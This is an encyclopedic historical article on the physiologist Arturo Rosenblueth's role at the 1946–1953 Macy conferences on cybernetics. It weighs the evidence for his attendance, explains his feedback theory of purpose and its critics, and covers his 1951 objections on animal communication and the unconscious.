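# Arturo Rosenblueth at the Macy conferences on cybernetics, 1946–1953

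## Rosenblueth, the ten conferences and the record of his attendance

Arturo Rosenblueth (1900–1970) was a Mexican physiologist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He belonged to the core group of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, ten meetings sponsored between 1946 and 1953 by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a charity that funds medical research. Mathematicians, physiologists, engineers, psychiatrists and social scientists met to argue about whether the same ideas could describe a nervous system, a computer and a society. Histories of the field routinely name Rosenblueth among the participants, but the surviving evidence only partly establishes how many of the ten meetings he attended.

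Rosenblueth came from Chihuahua, in northern Mexico, and studied medicine in Mexico City, Berlin and Paris. In 1927 he returned to Mexico City to teach physiology. Three years later he went to Harvard on a Guggenheim fellowship and joined the department of Walter Cannon, the physiologist who coined the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Cannon and Rosenblueth worked on the chemicals through which nerves act on organs. Ruth Guzik Glantz's Spanish-language study of Rosenblueth's life and work places cybernetics alongside his and Cannon's theory of "sympathins", the supposed chemical messengers of the sympathetic nerves.

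He also taught. In *El fisiologo Arturo Rosenblueth*, the physiologist Efrén del Pozo (1971) lists a weekly session on research in progress, courses on mathematics for physiologists and on electricity, and a monthly seminar on the scientific method. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the seminar. According to del Pozo, Wiener regarded his book *Cybernetics* (1948) as the product of those discussions and of his later work with Rosenblueth and others. Wiener dedicated the book to Rosenblueth, "for many years my companion in science".

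Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" in 1943. The next year Rosenblueth became professor of physiology at the National Autonomous University in Mexico City, and he later headed the physiology laboratory at the National Institute of Cardiology there. He therefore lived more than 3,000 kilometres from New York when the conferences began. He and Wiener still worked together, and in 1946 they published a mathematical model in the Institute's journal of an electrical impulse that keeps circling an obstacle in heart muscle instead of dying out. Such an impulse keeps going only if it travels slowly enough for the muscle ahead to recover before it arrives.

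### Terms, format and members

The conference titles include a few technical terms. Feedback is the return of part of a system's output, or of information about its results, to the same system as input. Negative feedback reduces the difference between the system's present state and its goal, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a room that is too warm. In circular causality, an effect acts back on its own cause. Teleology is explanation by purpose, though Rosenblueth used the word more narrowly, for behaviour controlled by negative feedback from a goal. He presented that idea at an earlier Macy meeting in 1942 and again at the first of the ten conferences.

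The conferences grew out of that 1942 meeting. On its page about the membership, the American Society for Cybernetics lists Rosenblueth among the few people from 1942 who went on to form the core group, along with the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and two organisers, Lawrence Frank and Frank Fremont-Smith. By March 1946 the group had 21 members, including the mathematicians Wiener, John von Neumann and Walter Pitts, the engineer Bigelow and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. Like Rosenblueth, Rafael Lorente de Nó and Ralph Gerard worked on nerves, and Lorente de Nó surveyed neurophysiology at the opening session.

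McCulloch chaired all ten meetings. Members of the core group had a standing invitation, and guests came for one meeting or a few. Fremont-Smith, who ran the series for the Foundation, had planned on at most five guests at a time, and this limit held until the third conference. He told the first gathering that "each group, when it comes together, is an experiment", and he valued free discussion above authoritative statements. Speakers presented unfinished work, and the organisers encouraged everyone else to interrupt. McCulloch concluded at the end that the members had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

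In this format, a member could attend and interrupt speakers all day without giving a paper, so a programme of papers does not reliably show who was in the room. A member's silence is not reliable evidence of absence either. F. S. C. Northrop, the only philosopher in the core group, found little interest in his subject at the first conference and rarely spoke again, but he remained a member.

### The surviving records

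The first five conferences have no transactions, the Foundation's name for its edited proceedings. After the third, McCulloch wrote a summary of the first three and sent it to those who had attended. The other records are fragments of a crude early attempt at recording and transcription, and notes Mead took in a private shorthand that nobody else has deciphered.

The record improves from the sixth conference on. Monoskop's *Cybernetics*, an online reference page, lists five volumes of transactions, published between 1949 and 1955. Four contain both the papers and the discussion. The fifth, for the tenth conference, contains only the papers. Hans-Lukas Teuber, one of the assistant editors, had thought that meeting so empty of content that he threatened to resign if its proceedings were published, and the editors compromised by leaving out the discussion. This omission makes Rosenblueth harder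 to trace, because his known contributions after 1946 are all remarks on other people's papers.

Most later accounts of the series draw on Steve Joshua Heims, who tracked down surviving participants and wrote *The Cybernetics Group* (1991). Heims writes in the preface that the book focuses on researchers in psychology, anthropology, sociology and psychiatry "rather than on the engineers, biologists, and mathematicians". Rosenblueth was a physiologist, so if Heims has little on him at a particular meeting, this focus may be the reason.

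The most convenient roster is the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, a summary that collates what Heims, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and others have written about each meeting. It lists the full core group for the first conference and only additions and deletions for later ones. Rosenblueth is in the original list and never among the deletions, but this does not establish that he attended all ten conferences. The summary marks a member as missing only where an earlier author happened to mention the absence, and the Society warns against treating it as a definitive core roster for any conference.

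The warning is well founded, because the recorded additions and deletions are inconsistent. The American Society for Cybernetics deletes Bateson at the eighth conference and never restores him, yet reports that he gave a talk on humour at the ninth. It deletes the psychologist Heinrich Klüver at the fourth, yet reports that he proposed research at the sixth. The compilers do consider the guest lists definitive, but the list for the fourth conference omits the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, whose paper was the main event there. Given these errors, the fact that the compilers did not delete a name is weak evidence that the person attended.

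McCulloch's papers are closer to the events. His *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946) is a 27-page file at the American Philosophical Society. The catalogue entry lists Rosenblueth and all 20 other core members among the people the file concerns, but this is not evidence that they attended. The entry also lists seven people who are not on the Society's roster for that meeting, including the logician Kurt Gödel, the statistician Abraham Wald and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The file may include people whom the organisers considered inviting or whom the speakers discussed.

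The University of Illinois Library's *The Cybernetics Thought Collective (Digital Surrogates)* includes, among its digitised McCulloch papers, a file on Macy Foundation meetings "I-X", dated 1946 to 1955. In 2004 the German media historian Claus Pias published a separate volume of documents on the conferences. Papers like these are the most likely place to find an attendance list for the second to fifth meetings.

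### The ten meetings

The conference titles in the table come from the American Society for Cybernetics. "Present" means someone reports Rosenblueth speaking at the meeting. "Open" means he was a core member at the time and the Society reports neither a contribution from him nor an absence.

| No. | Date | Title | Evidence on Rosenblueth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–9 March 1946 (or 21–22 March) | Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems | Present: spoke after Wiener in the second session. Later accounts only; no transactions |
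| 2 | 17–18 October 1946 | Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems | Open; no transactions |
| 3 | 13–14 March 1947 | As for the second | Open; no transactions |
| 4 | 23–24 October 1947 | Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems | Open; no transactions |
| 5 | 18–19 March 1948 | As for the fourth | Open; no transactions |
| 6 | 24–25 March 1949 | As for the fourth; the members adopted the name "cybernetics" during the meeting | Open; transactions include discussion |
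| 7 | 23–24 March 1950 | Cybernetics: Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems | Open; transactions include discussion |
| 8 | 15–16 March 1951 | As for the seventh | Present: spoke several times; transactions include discussion |
| 9 | 20–21 March 1952 | As for the seventh | Open; transactions include discussion |
| 10 | 22–24 April 1953 | As for the seventh | Probably absent: not in the caption of the group photograph; transactions have papers only |

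The first nine conferences took place in New York, as the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics “Thought Collective”* also notes. The tenth was held in Princeton, supposedly to suit von Neumann, though he had stopped attending by then.

Sources differ on when the series began. The American Society for Cybernetics dates the first conference to 8–9 March 1946, while other accounts give 21–22 March. The catalogue entry for McCulloch's file gives only the year. The difference doesn't affect the case that Rosenblueth attended, but it would matter to anyone comparing the meeting with his letters or travel papers, since he could have been in a different country two weeks earlier or later.

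Of the two meetings marked "present", March 1951 has the better evidence. Rosenblueth objected to a paper on animal communication and joined in arguments about the unconscious and psychiatry, and his remarks can be checked in the transactions the Foundation published the following year. There is no comparable record for March 1946. The Society reports that he followed Wiener and spoke about purposive behaviour, but its compilers worked decades later from historians who had relied on unpublished papers and old memories. Still, the report gives his subject and his place in the programme, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

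There are two weak hints about whether Rosenblueth attended the early meetings. Immediately after the second conference, Lawrence Frank held a separate meeting on "teleological mechanisms" at the New York Academy of Sciences. Its featured speakers had all been at the conference: Wiener, McCulloch, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson and the one guest, Livingston. Teleological mechanisms were Rosenblueth's subject as much as anyone's, so his absence from that list might mean that he was not in New York in October 1946, or just that Frank thought Wiener could cover the subject. A year later, the guests at the fourth conference included a García Ramos, presumably Juan García Ramos, who worked with Rosenblueth in Mexico City. This makes it a little more likely that Rosenblueth came too, since a junior colleague would more naturally travel with him than alone, but he could as easily have sent García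 Ramos in his place.

The evidence for the tenth conference, held at Princeton in April 1953, is a group photograph whose caption does not name Rosenblueth. This suggests that he was absent, since a core member who had come all the way from Mexico would probably have stayed for the picture. It is not conclusive, because people who arrive late, leave early or step out briefly can miss a group photograph. No discussion from that conference was published, so there are no recorded remarks that could show he attended.

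Rosenblueth's attendance is firmly established at only two of the ten conferences, the first and the eighth. He was probably absent from one, and his attendance at the other seven is uncertain, so the true total could be a good deal higher. For 1949, 1950 and 1952, the transactions are the place to look because they contain lists of participants and a record of what people said. The remarks are better evidence of attendance, since a list may include members who accepted but stayed at home, while anyone recorded interrupting a speaker was certainly there.

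### What might have kept him away

Only one of Rosenblueth's absences, the one in 1953, has any evidence behind it. The obvious possible explanation is distance, since New York was a long way to go for two days of talk and he had a laboratory to run in Mexico City. McCulloch opened the ninth conference, in March 1952, by regretting that conflicting schedules had kept a number of the regulars away. The remark fits Rosenblueth, whether or not McCulloch had him in mind.

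Distance cannot fully explain his attendance record, though. According to biographical summaries, Rosenblueth returned to Harvard for periods between 1947 and 1949, and again in 1951 and 1952, on Rockefeller Foundation grants to work with Wiener. Those years include the third to sixth conferences and the eighth and ninth. If he was in Massachusetts during any of them, New York was a few hours away by train. The summaries don't give the months he spent in each place, so drawing conclusions about any single meeting would require his correspondence.

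The other possible explanation for Rosenblueth's absence is Wiener's abrupt break with McCulloch and Pitts, which historians usually date to the winter of 1951–52. Rosenblueth was Wiener's closest scientific friend, and he might have stayed away out of loyalty or because the meetings had become uncomfortable. The American Society for Cybernetics says Wiener attended neither the eighth conference nor any later one, but it gives no reason, so its account does not show that the quarrel caused his withdrawal.

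The quarrel cannot explain Wiener's absence from the eighth conference, which met in March 1951, some months before the break. According to Monoskop, Wiener was in Paris for a couple of months around a congress on cybernetics in January 1951, and he may not have been back in time. The quarrel would explain why he never returned to the conferences afterwards.

Rosenblueth attended the March 1951 conference, which Wiener missed, and spoke freely there, so he was not attending merely as Wiener's partner. The quarrel had not happened yet, however, so his attendance does not show that he was indifferent to it. The real test is the ninth conference, in March 1952, which was the first after the break, but whether he attended is not yet established. If the transactions record him arguing with McCulloch's guests there, that would count against the loyalty theory. If he was absent, loyalty and a full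 laboratory schedule would explain it about equally well, and probably only a letter from him declining the invitation could show which was the reason.

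## Purpose explained by feedback: his presentations of 1942 and 1946

At the first conference, in March 1946, Rosenblueth repeated an argument he had presented at a smaller Macy Foundation meeting in New York in May 1942. No transcript of either meeting has surfaced, but he, Wiener and Bigelow published the argument between the two, so the argument itself is much better documented than his presentations of it.

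The idea grew out of anti-aircraft gunnery. Aeroplanes had become so fast that a gunner had to aim at where the target would be when the shell arrived, and early in the war Wiener and Bigelow worked on a machine to predict that position. Wiener explains in *Cybernetics* that the work forced them to think about people, since the gunner and the pilot were both parts of the system. They concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback. A person picks up a pencil without ordering each muscle to contract in turn. The nervous system continually receives information about how far the hand still is from the pencil, and the movement keeps reducing that distance.

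Engineers already knew that feedback systems can fail by overcorrecting. If a ship's steering engine corrects too abruptly, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the rudder swings wildly from side to side. Wiener and Bigelow therefore asked Rosenblueth whether any disease makes patients overshoot in the same way when they reach for something. He immediately named purpose tremor and said that it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

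Wiener considered this a "most significant confirmation". It is some evidence, because he and Bigelow had worked out the symptom before they knew of the disease, but a resemblance between two failures does not prove that they have the same cause. Wiener also had a case in which too little feedback, rather than too much, disables a movement. Tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis, damages the nerves that carry signals about the position of the limbs, and patients who cannot make up for the loss by watching their hands cannot pick up the pencil at all.

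### The meeting of May 1942

The 1942 meeting, which Fremont-Smith called "Cerebral Inhibition", was by invitation only. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, the agenda covered hypnotism and the conditioned reflex, and the featured speakers were Milton Erickson and Howard Liddell. Rosenblueth was not on the programme, but the Society, relying mainly on Heims, describes his contribution as a presentation and a lecture, and reports that it "resonated with everyone present".

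Bateson remembered the discussion as less formal. In Stewart Brand's interview with Bateson and Mead, *For God's Sake, Margaret* (1976), he said that "cerebral inhibition" was a respectable name for hypnosis and that most of the talk about feedback took place "over lunch". Mead objected at once that he always told people this, but that she had not sat in the same place at lunch.

Two of Rosenblueth's colleagues, McCulloch and Wiener, also left accounts of the meeting. McCulloch, who attended, writes in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics* that the substance of the joint paper "was presented" there. Wiener, writing only about five years afterwards, describes Rosenblueth as "disseminating" the ideas there, which could refer to a lecture or a conversation.

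These accounts can be reconciled if Rosenblueth, who gave no scheduled paper, outlined the ideas informally to the whole group during discussion and continued at lunch. This is the most likely reading, and it is consistent with Bateson's "most". The Society's word "lecture" doesn't settle the matter, because its account of the meeting is careless elsewhere. The Society writes that Rosenblueth and McCulloch returned afterwards "to their research at MIT", but Rosenblueth was at Harvard and McCulloch had moved to Chicago the previous autumn.

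### The argument in print

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) consider only an object's input (outside events that modify it) and output (the changes it produces in its surroundings), not its internal structure. Their argument depends on this restriction, since a torpedo and a cat have almost nothing in common inside. They define behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. This definition covers nearly everything, so they divide behaviour into classes.

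They first classify behaviour as active if the object itself is the source of the energy in its output, and as passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it only controls energy that remains in the air around it.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random if not. By a goal they mean a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. In their view, not every machine is purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed to behave randomly. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement has no final condition to reach, and a gun can be fired at random as well as at a target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because reaching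 the target is part of how it works.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors concede that this definition is vague and even "operationally largely meaningless". They keep it because of what people experience when they act. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the muscles follow automatically. They suggest that physiologists had failed to explain voluntary action because stimulating the motor areas of the brain sets off the output pathways without setting off a purpose. This argument is awkward for them because they had promised to study only outputs that can be observed from outside, and the experience of choosing is not one.

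Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback while the act is under way. Rosenblueth and his colleagues call it teleological when it involves negative feedback. They exclude positive feedback, which adds to the input without correcting anything, as when an electrical amplifier returns part of its output with the same sign as the original signal.

Their example of purposeful behaviour without feedback during the movement is a snake striking at a frog. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. Similarly, an engineer could set a machine to hit a lamp even if the machine could not detect light. This seems to contradict their statement that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They explain that some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". The snake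 has to locate the frog before it strikes, but it gets no further guidance after that.

The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows a source of stimulation without anticipating its path, and a bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because smell gives it information about distance but not time. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction by heading for where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both target and stone, and shooting with a bow or a sling requires a higher order still. Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggest, without offering an experiment in support, that other mammals may manage only low orders of prediction and that this may be part of what separates them from humans.

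This classification allowed them to bring back teleology, which scientists had largely abandoned. The old objection was that a purpose lies in the future, so explaining an act by its purpose puts the cause after the effect. Nothing in a feedback system acts backwards in time. The torpedo turns because of the gap between its present course and the target's present position, and each turn changes the gap that governs the next. Such a system can be completely deterministic, so Rosenblueth and his co-authors contrasted teleology with non-teleology, not with determinism.

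The historian Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the paper "erased the difference between machines, animals, and, indeed, humans", and traces this to Rosenblueth's thinking. He is right about behaviour, since the three men had so far found no qualitative difference that would call for separate methods of study. But they insisted on deep differences in structure, and remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and machines mostly of metal. The fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second, compared with a million or more in electronic equipment. A television receiver builds its picture one point at a time, while the human eye uses some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods side by side.

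### How a correction becomes a tremor

Rosenblueth and colleagues compare a patient with cerebellar disease to a machine that steers towards a moving light. The patient looks normal at rest, but when he picks up a glass of water and tries to drink, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his lips, until the water spills. Similarly, if the machine overshoots badly, a stronger signal turns it back, it overshoots again by more, and eventually it misses the light altogether. From this likeness they "venture to suggest" that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

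An illustration, which is not in the paper, shows why the same rule can steady a hand or make it shake. Suppose the hand is 8 cm to the right of its target and each step corrects a fraction *g* of the error. The remaining error is the old error multiplied by (1 − *g*). A negative error means the hand is now to the left of the target.

| Fraction corrected, *g* | Multiplier, 1 − *g* | Error in cm at successive steps | Result |
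|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Closes in smoothly |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 8, −6.4, 5.12, −4.10 | Overshoots, but settles |
| 2 | −1 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Swings for ever |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 8, −9.6, 11.52, −13.82 | Swings ever wider |

Every correction in the table points towards the target, even those that leave the hand farther from it. The hand settles only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so *g* must be between 0 and 2. A hand with *g* = 1.8 crosses the target repeatedly but still arrives, so overshooting alone is not the disease.

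McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, state the general rule in terms of gain, the ratio of what returns after one trip around the loop to the original disturbance. Feedback regulates a system only if it opposes the change and the gain is below one. At a gain of one, the disturbance keeps oscillating. Above one, it grows until it destroys the system or until the swings become large enough that the gain falls to one. In the illustration, the size of the multiplier corresponds to the gain.

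Delay can have the same effect as excessive force. With *g* = 1.2 and up-to-date reports, the hand goes from 8 cm to −1.6 and then 0.32, almost at the target. If each correction instead uses the error from one step earlier, the sequence runs 8, 8, −1.6, −11.2, −9.28, 4.16, 15.3. The hand has already passed the target when a correction based on the old error moves it further in the same direction. This is what the 1943 paper means by negative feedback that becomes positive at certain frequencies, because the correction arrives so late that it increases the error. Neither calculation shows which fault, if either, a damaged cerebellum produces. That would take measurements on patients, and Wiener wrote that he and Rosenblueth regarded their paper as only a programme for a large body of experiments.

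### The talk of March 1946

Rosenblueth was scheduled to speak at the first of the ten conferences. Pias, who prints the agenda, points out that the organisers arranged the talks in pairs. Von Neumann was to speak on digital computers and Lorente de Nó on the biological analogy, followed by Wiener on goal-seeking machines and Rosenblueth on the biological analogy. The agenda is better evidence of what was planned than of what happened, but the American Society for Cybernetics gives a matching account of the session and adds that Rosenblueth spoke along the same lines as in his 1942 presentation.

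The pairing gave Rosenblueth the same role he had when Wiener and Bigelow first brought him their question, which was to supply an organism in which to look for the engineers' mechanism. No surviving account lists the examples he chose. The cerebellar patient would have been an obvious choice, but that is a guess. The closest record to minutes of the meeting is McCulloch's later summary, which Pias reprints as *An Account of the First Three Conferences on Teleological Mechanisms*.

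Rosenblueth may not have got through his talk without interruption. Wiener described the meeting as mostly instructive papers, but McCulloch said there were no papers and that the others challenged every speaker "again and again for his obscurity". He also recalled Wiener demanding to be allowed to finish a sentence. The two descriptions could both be accurate if the speakers had prepared orderly surveys but the audience would not let them deliver any.

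### What the two audiences took from him

In the best-known story about the effect of Rosenblueth's ideas, Mead was so absorbed in his 1942 lecture that she broke a tooth without noticing. That is the American Society for Cybernetics' version. McCulloch places the incident in "the heat of battle" at the later conferences, which would suggest that she was excited by the arguments in general. The story is therefore poor evidence of what she learned from Rosenblueth.

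What people did afterwards is better evidence. McCulloch writes that after the 1942 meeting he and Rosenblueth "conspired" to have Fremont-Smith hold a series of interdisciplinary meetings to spread the ideas to people who could use them. The American Society for Cybernetics says the pressure for the meetings came from McCulloch, who started at once, and Bateson, who wrote to Fremont-Smith as soon as the war ended. The two accounts are compatible, but only McCulloch says Rosenblueth was involved.

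The conference was originally planned for biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, but Fremont-Smith added social scientists on Bateson's recommendation. In September 1946 Bateson organised a further meeting, "Teleological Mechanisms in Society", where social scientists could hear Wiener and von Neumann. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton attended. Within six months of Rosenblueth's second talk, Bateson was applying to societies the vocabulary that Rosenblueth had used for a patient's hand and a machine's steering.

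McCulloch was drawn to the question of what happens when an organism contains many such loops. In the *Recapitulation*, delivered at Frank's meeting in New York that October, McCulloch and Pitts credit the 1943 paper with the conclusion that negative feedback controls purposeful behaviour. They add that an animal cannot swallow and inhale at once, so one circuit must be able to inhibit another. They also cite experiments in which hungry, sexually deprived rats preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. Preferences that run in a circle cannot be amounts of a single quantity called value. This raises a question that did not arise in the 1943 paper, which gave each object only one goal.

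They were more cautious about societies than Bateson's enthusiasm might suggest. They wrote that feedback seemed to occur in ecology, anthropology and public opinion but was not always negative, and that it would take years of data to find out whether it explained the stability and apparent purposes of human groups. In 1946, then, the social scientists had taken from Rosenblueth a promising but untested hypothesis about their own subject.

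### Richard Taylor's objection

The most direct criticism came from Richard Taylor, a philosopher outside the group. In October 1950, in the journal that had published the original paper, he argued that its definition of purpose was far too broad. Almost any active process ends in some definite relation to something else, and an observer who is free to interpret can call that ending a goal. For example, a clock's hands reach the same position every noon. Rosenblueth and his co-authors had ruled clocks out, but it is hard to see why their definition, as worded, excludes them. Taylor thought that purpose in the ordinary sense involves a desire for something and a belief about how to get it, and that the 1943 definition had left out both.

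Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the same issue with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They held that purpose is useful in science only if an observer can recognise it from the act itself, without speculating about the nature of the thing that acts. If a machine and an animal show the same observable traits, the word "purposeful" applies to both or to neither. They accepted that people differ from machines in many ways, but maintained that the same methods of study suit both.

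Taylor was right about the broad definition. The phrase "may be interpreted" doesn't limit what an observer can call a goal, and in their reply Rosenblueth and Wiener defended their method without supplying a limit. The narrower category, behaviour under negative feedback, is much easier to defend because it can be tested. A target-seeking torpedo pushed off course turns back towards the target. A clock whose hands are pushed forward an hour stays an hour fast, so it fails the test, as does a snake once its strike has begun. A thermostat passes. Taylor would have called that another false positive, since nobody thinks a thermostat wants a warm room, but Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept the thermostat as purposeful, which leaves a dispute mostly about how to use the word "purpose".

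Taylor's other example is a stronger objection. A man may grope in the dark for matches that are not there. His search is plainly purposeful, but he can receive no signals from matches that do not exist, so on the 1943 account nothing is guiding him. The natural solution is to place the goal inside the man, as a stored standard against which he compares what his fingers find. Even a thermostat has such a standard in its temperature setting. But the standard is part of internal structure, which Rosenblueth and his co-authors had excluded from the start. The feedback theory of purpose can explain the man's search only if that exclusion is relaxed, and Rosenblueth showed no sign of wanting to relax it when he returned to the conferences in March 1951.

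## His objections in the recorded discussions: animal communication, the unconscious and psychiatry

The eighth conference, in March 1951, was mostly about communication, with sessions on group problem-solving, language, hypnosis, animals, a maze-solving machine and information theory. Rosenblueth spoke in at least three of them, and his best-remembered remarks are objections to the words other people used.

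The American Society for Cybernetics, drawing on Heims and Dupuy, describes three of Rosenblueth's objections. It paraphrases him throughout, so "mentalist" and "nonsense" may be the historians' words rather than his.

### Birch on animal communication

Herbert Birch, a guest who studied animal communication, distinguished between animals that merely affect one another's behaviour and animals that communicate. He thought true communication occurs in humans and higher animals and involves anticipation, intention, symbols, learning and social engagement. In October 1946 the psychologist Theodore Schneirla had told the group how army ants influence one another by touch and chemical signals. Birch would presumably have called this interaction rather than communication, since an ant can change what other ants do without trying to tell them anything.

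Rosenblueth and Bigelow were very critical. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, they objected that Birch's terms were ambiguous, and that their mentalism conflicted with the approach behind the two men's own work. The Society does not report a reply from Birch.

Birch could have dealt with the ambiguity by defining his terms. The charge of mentalism is more serious, but Rosenblueth and Bigelow were in a weak position to make it. They had justified using the word "purpose" by tying it to observable behaviour, and Birch's terms could be treated the same way. They had already done this for anticipation, with their example of a cat that heads for where the mouse will be.

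Intention is a little harder to establish. If a dog barks at a closed door, an observer can check whether it stops when someone opens the door, tries scratching if barking fails, and stays quiet when the house is empty. A dog that does all three is adjusting its behaviour until another creature does what it needs, which is negative feedback with the other creature's action as the goal. An animal whose alarm call runs its full length whether or not anyone reacts would fail these tests. This is close to Birch's distinction, in the terms Rosenblueth used for torpedoes.

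Learning can also be judged by outward behavior. At the ninth conference, a year later, Bigelow and Pitts pressed the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby to explain how his homeostat, a machine that restores its own stability after a disturbance, could be said to learn. They were asking what the machine did to deserve the word "learn", the same demand that Bigelow and Rosenblueth had made of Birch. The exchange is therefore less ironic than it seems to the American Society for Cybernetics, which thinks Bigelow and Pitts had adopted the mentalist position they used to attack.

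Symbols are harder because they can stand for something absent. An experimenter might show from the outside that an animal uses a sign for an absent object, but explaining how would require looking inside the animal, as with Taylor's man and the missing matches.

Rosenblueth's definition of purpose therefore required him to ask what an observer would have to see before applying each term on Birch's list, but not to reject the list. Birch could have answered for most of the terms. If Rosenblueth meant that such terms had no place in science however anyone defined them, he was stricter with Birch than with himself, since the 1943 paper had appealed to the experience of choosing to drink a glass of water. The Society describes Birch's notions as "inimical" to the two men's approach, which suggests the stricter objection, but the word is the summariser's and not necessarily Rosenblueth's.

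### Kubie and the unconscious

Kubie, a psychoanalyst who also knew some physiology, held his session on hypnosis just before Birch's. Sarla (Σαρλά, 2020), in *Η εξορία της συνείδησης* ("The Exile of Consciousness"), traces Kubie's interest in closed nerve circuits back to 1930. About ten years later he proposed that involuntary repetition is the core of every neurosis, and that circular nerve pathways are its physical basis. Rosenblueth objected to the word "unconscious", but he could hardly have objected to the idea of a circulating impulse, since he and Wiener had modelled one in heart muscle.

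Kubie had explained his view in a paper at the sixth conference, in 1949. He held that a person's mental processes divide early in life into conscious and unconscious ones, and that the unconscious ones go on shaping the person's life unnoticed. Even a contented, productive person may owe some of that productivity to hidden neurotic forces. Kubie therefore classed an act as normal or neurotic according to why the person does it. In his account, the same activity can have both healthy and neurotic motives, and a small change in circumstances, or simply growing older, can change which of them controls it.

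His listeners found this difficult. In 1950 Pitts asked what the unconscious was for, and complained that the division between conscious and unconscious had logical gaps. Fremont-Smith remarked at that meeting that everyone had at last partly understood Kubie at the same time. He thought earlier discussions of the unconscious had made people anxious, and that they had avoided the subject.

Rosenblueth went further than Pitts. According to Σαρλά, he argued that a mental event, like a nerve impulse, either happens or does not, so it makes no sense to say that a mental event happened "unconsciously". The American Society for Cybernetics adds that he was attacking the idea that a mental event could leave a memory and still be unconscious.

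The first step of this argument is true of every event, including those nobody notices. To reach his conclusion, Rosenblueth also needed the premise that a mental event must be conscious if it happens at all, which Kubie denied. The comparison with a nerve impulse makes the argument look better than it is. A nerve fibre either fires or stays silent, so Rosenblueth would have been right if "unconscious" meant "half-happening". Kubie, however, meant an event that happens fully but that the person cannot report. Many nerve impulses fit this description, such as those that narrow the pupil in bright light.

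In a hypothetical example that is not from the transactions, a hypnotist tells a man to open the window when the clock strikes and to forget having been told. When the clock strikes, the man opens the window and explains that the room is stuffy. Rosenblueth could say that the instruction left a trace in the nervous system which affects the man's movements but not what he says about them. Kubie could say that the man has an unconscious reason. They would agree about everything an observer could record. Rosenblueth's argument shows only that the trace should not be called "mental". It does not refute Kubie's claim that people often act for reasons they cannot report.

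Wiener had already suggested an answer in *Cybernetics*, which he dedicated to Rosenblueth. Σαρλά quotes the book for the view that the mind stores information at several levels of accessibility, and stores far more than introspection can reach. Rosenblueth's distinction between happening and not happening doesn't account for the fact that an event can have fully happened and still be more or less accessible afterwards.

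A better objection is close to the one Rosenblueth made. If Kubie's hidden cause is an impulse going round a circuit, Kubie would need to show that its content matters to justify calling it a wish or a fear. In the hypnosis case the content does matter, because the man opens the window, which the hypnotist mentioned, and does not water the plants. With a neurosis, the analyst has to infer the content from the symptom, with no hypnotist to confirm it, so the physiologist has more reason to doubt.

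Kubie's reply to Rosenblueth addressed a different complaint. He said the discussion reminded him of old arguments over behaviourism, the school that restricted psychology to observable behaviour. Behaviourists so disliked talk of conscious and unconscious processes that they invented substitutes, such as "verbal" and "non-verbal". Kubie thought this was foolish, because people use many terms in science and ordinary life that are hard to define and still know what they mean by them.

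That is a reasonable reply to someone who finds "unconscious" vague, but Rosenblueth had called it incoherent. Kubie would have done better to use the substitute he mocked. An observer can check what a person can and cannot put into words, and much of what Kubie said about the unconscious can be restated in those terms.

The pages Σαρλά's thesis cites for this exchange, 424–425 of Pias's edition of the transactions, belong to Kubie's 1951 session on hypnosis, but the thesis assigns the exchange to the ninth conference, in March 1952. This looks like a numbering mistake, since the thesis also numbers some of the other conferences one too high. It is therefore not evidence that Rosenblueth attended the 1952 conference, the first after Wiener broke with McCulloch.

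Rosenblueth may have raised the subject of the unconscious twice. The pages in Pias fall in the first third of Kubie's session, but the cumulative index to the original transactions lists the argument about the unconscious at pages 130–132 of the 1951 volume, at the end of the session, since Birch's begins on page 134. The most likely explanation is that Rosenblueth objected early on and returned to the subject after an argument about psychiatry, which the index lists at pages 127–129.

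### Whether psychiatry needs its own methods

In that argument, Rosenblueth claimed that the general approach and language of natural science could handle the problems that psychiatrists deal with. Pitts thought the psychiatrists had to show that their methods were scientific or improve them until they were. Kubie also wanted psychoanalysis to be a science, so the disagreement was about what would have to change for it to become one.

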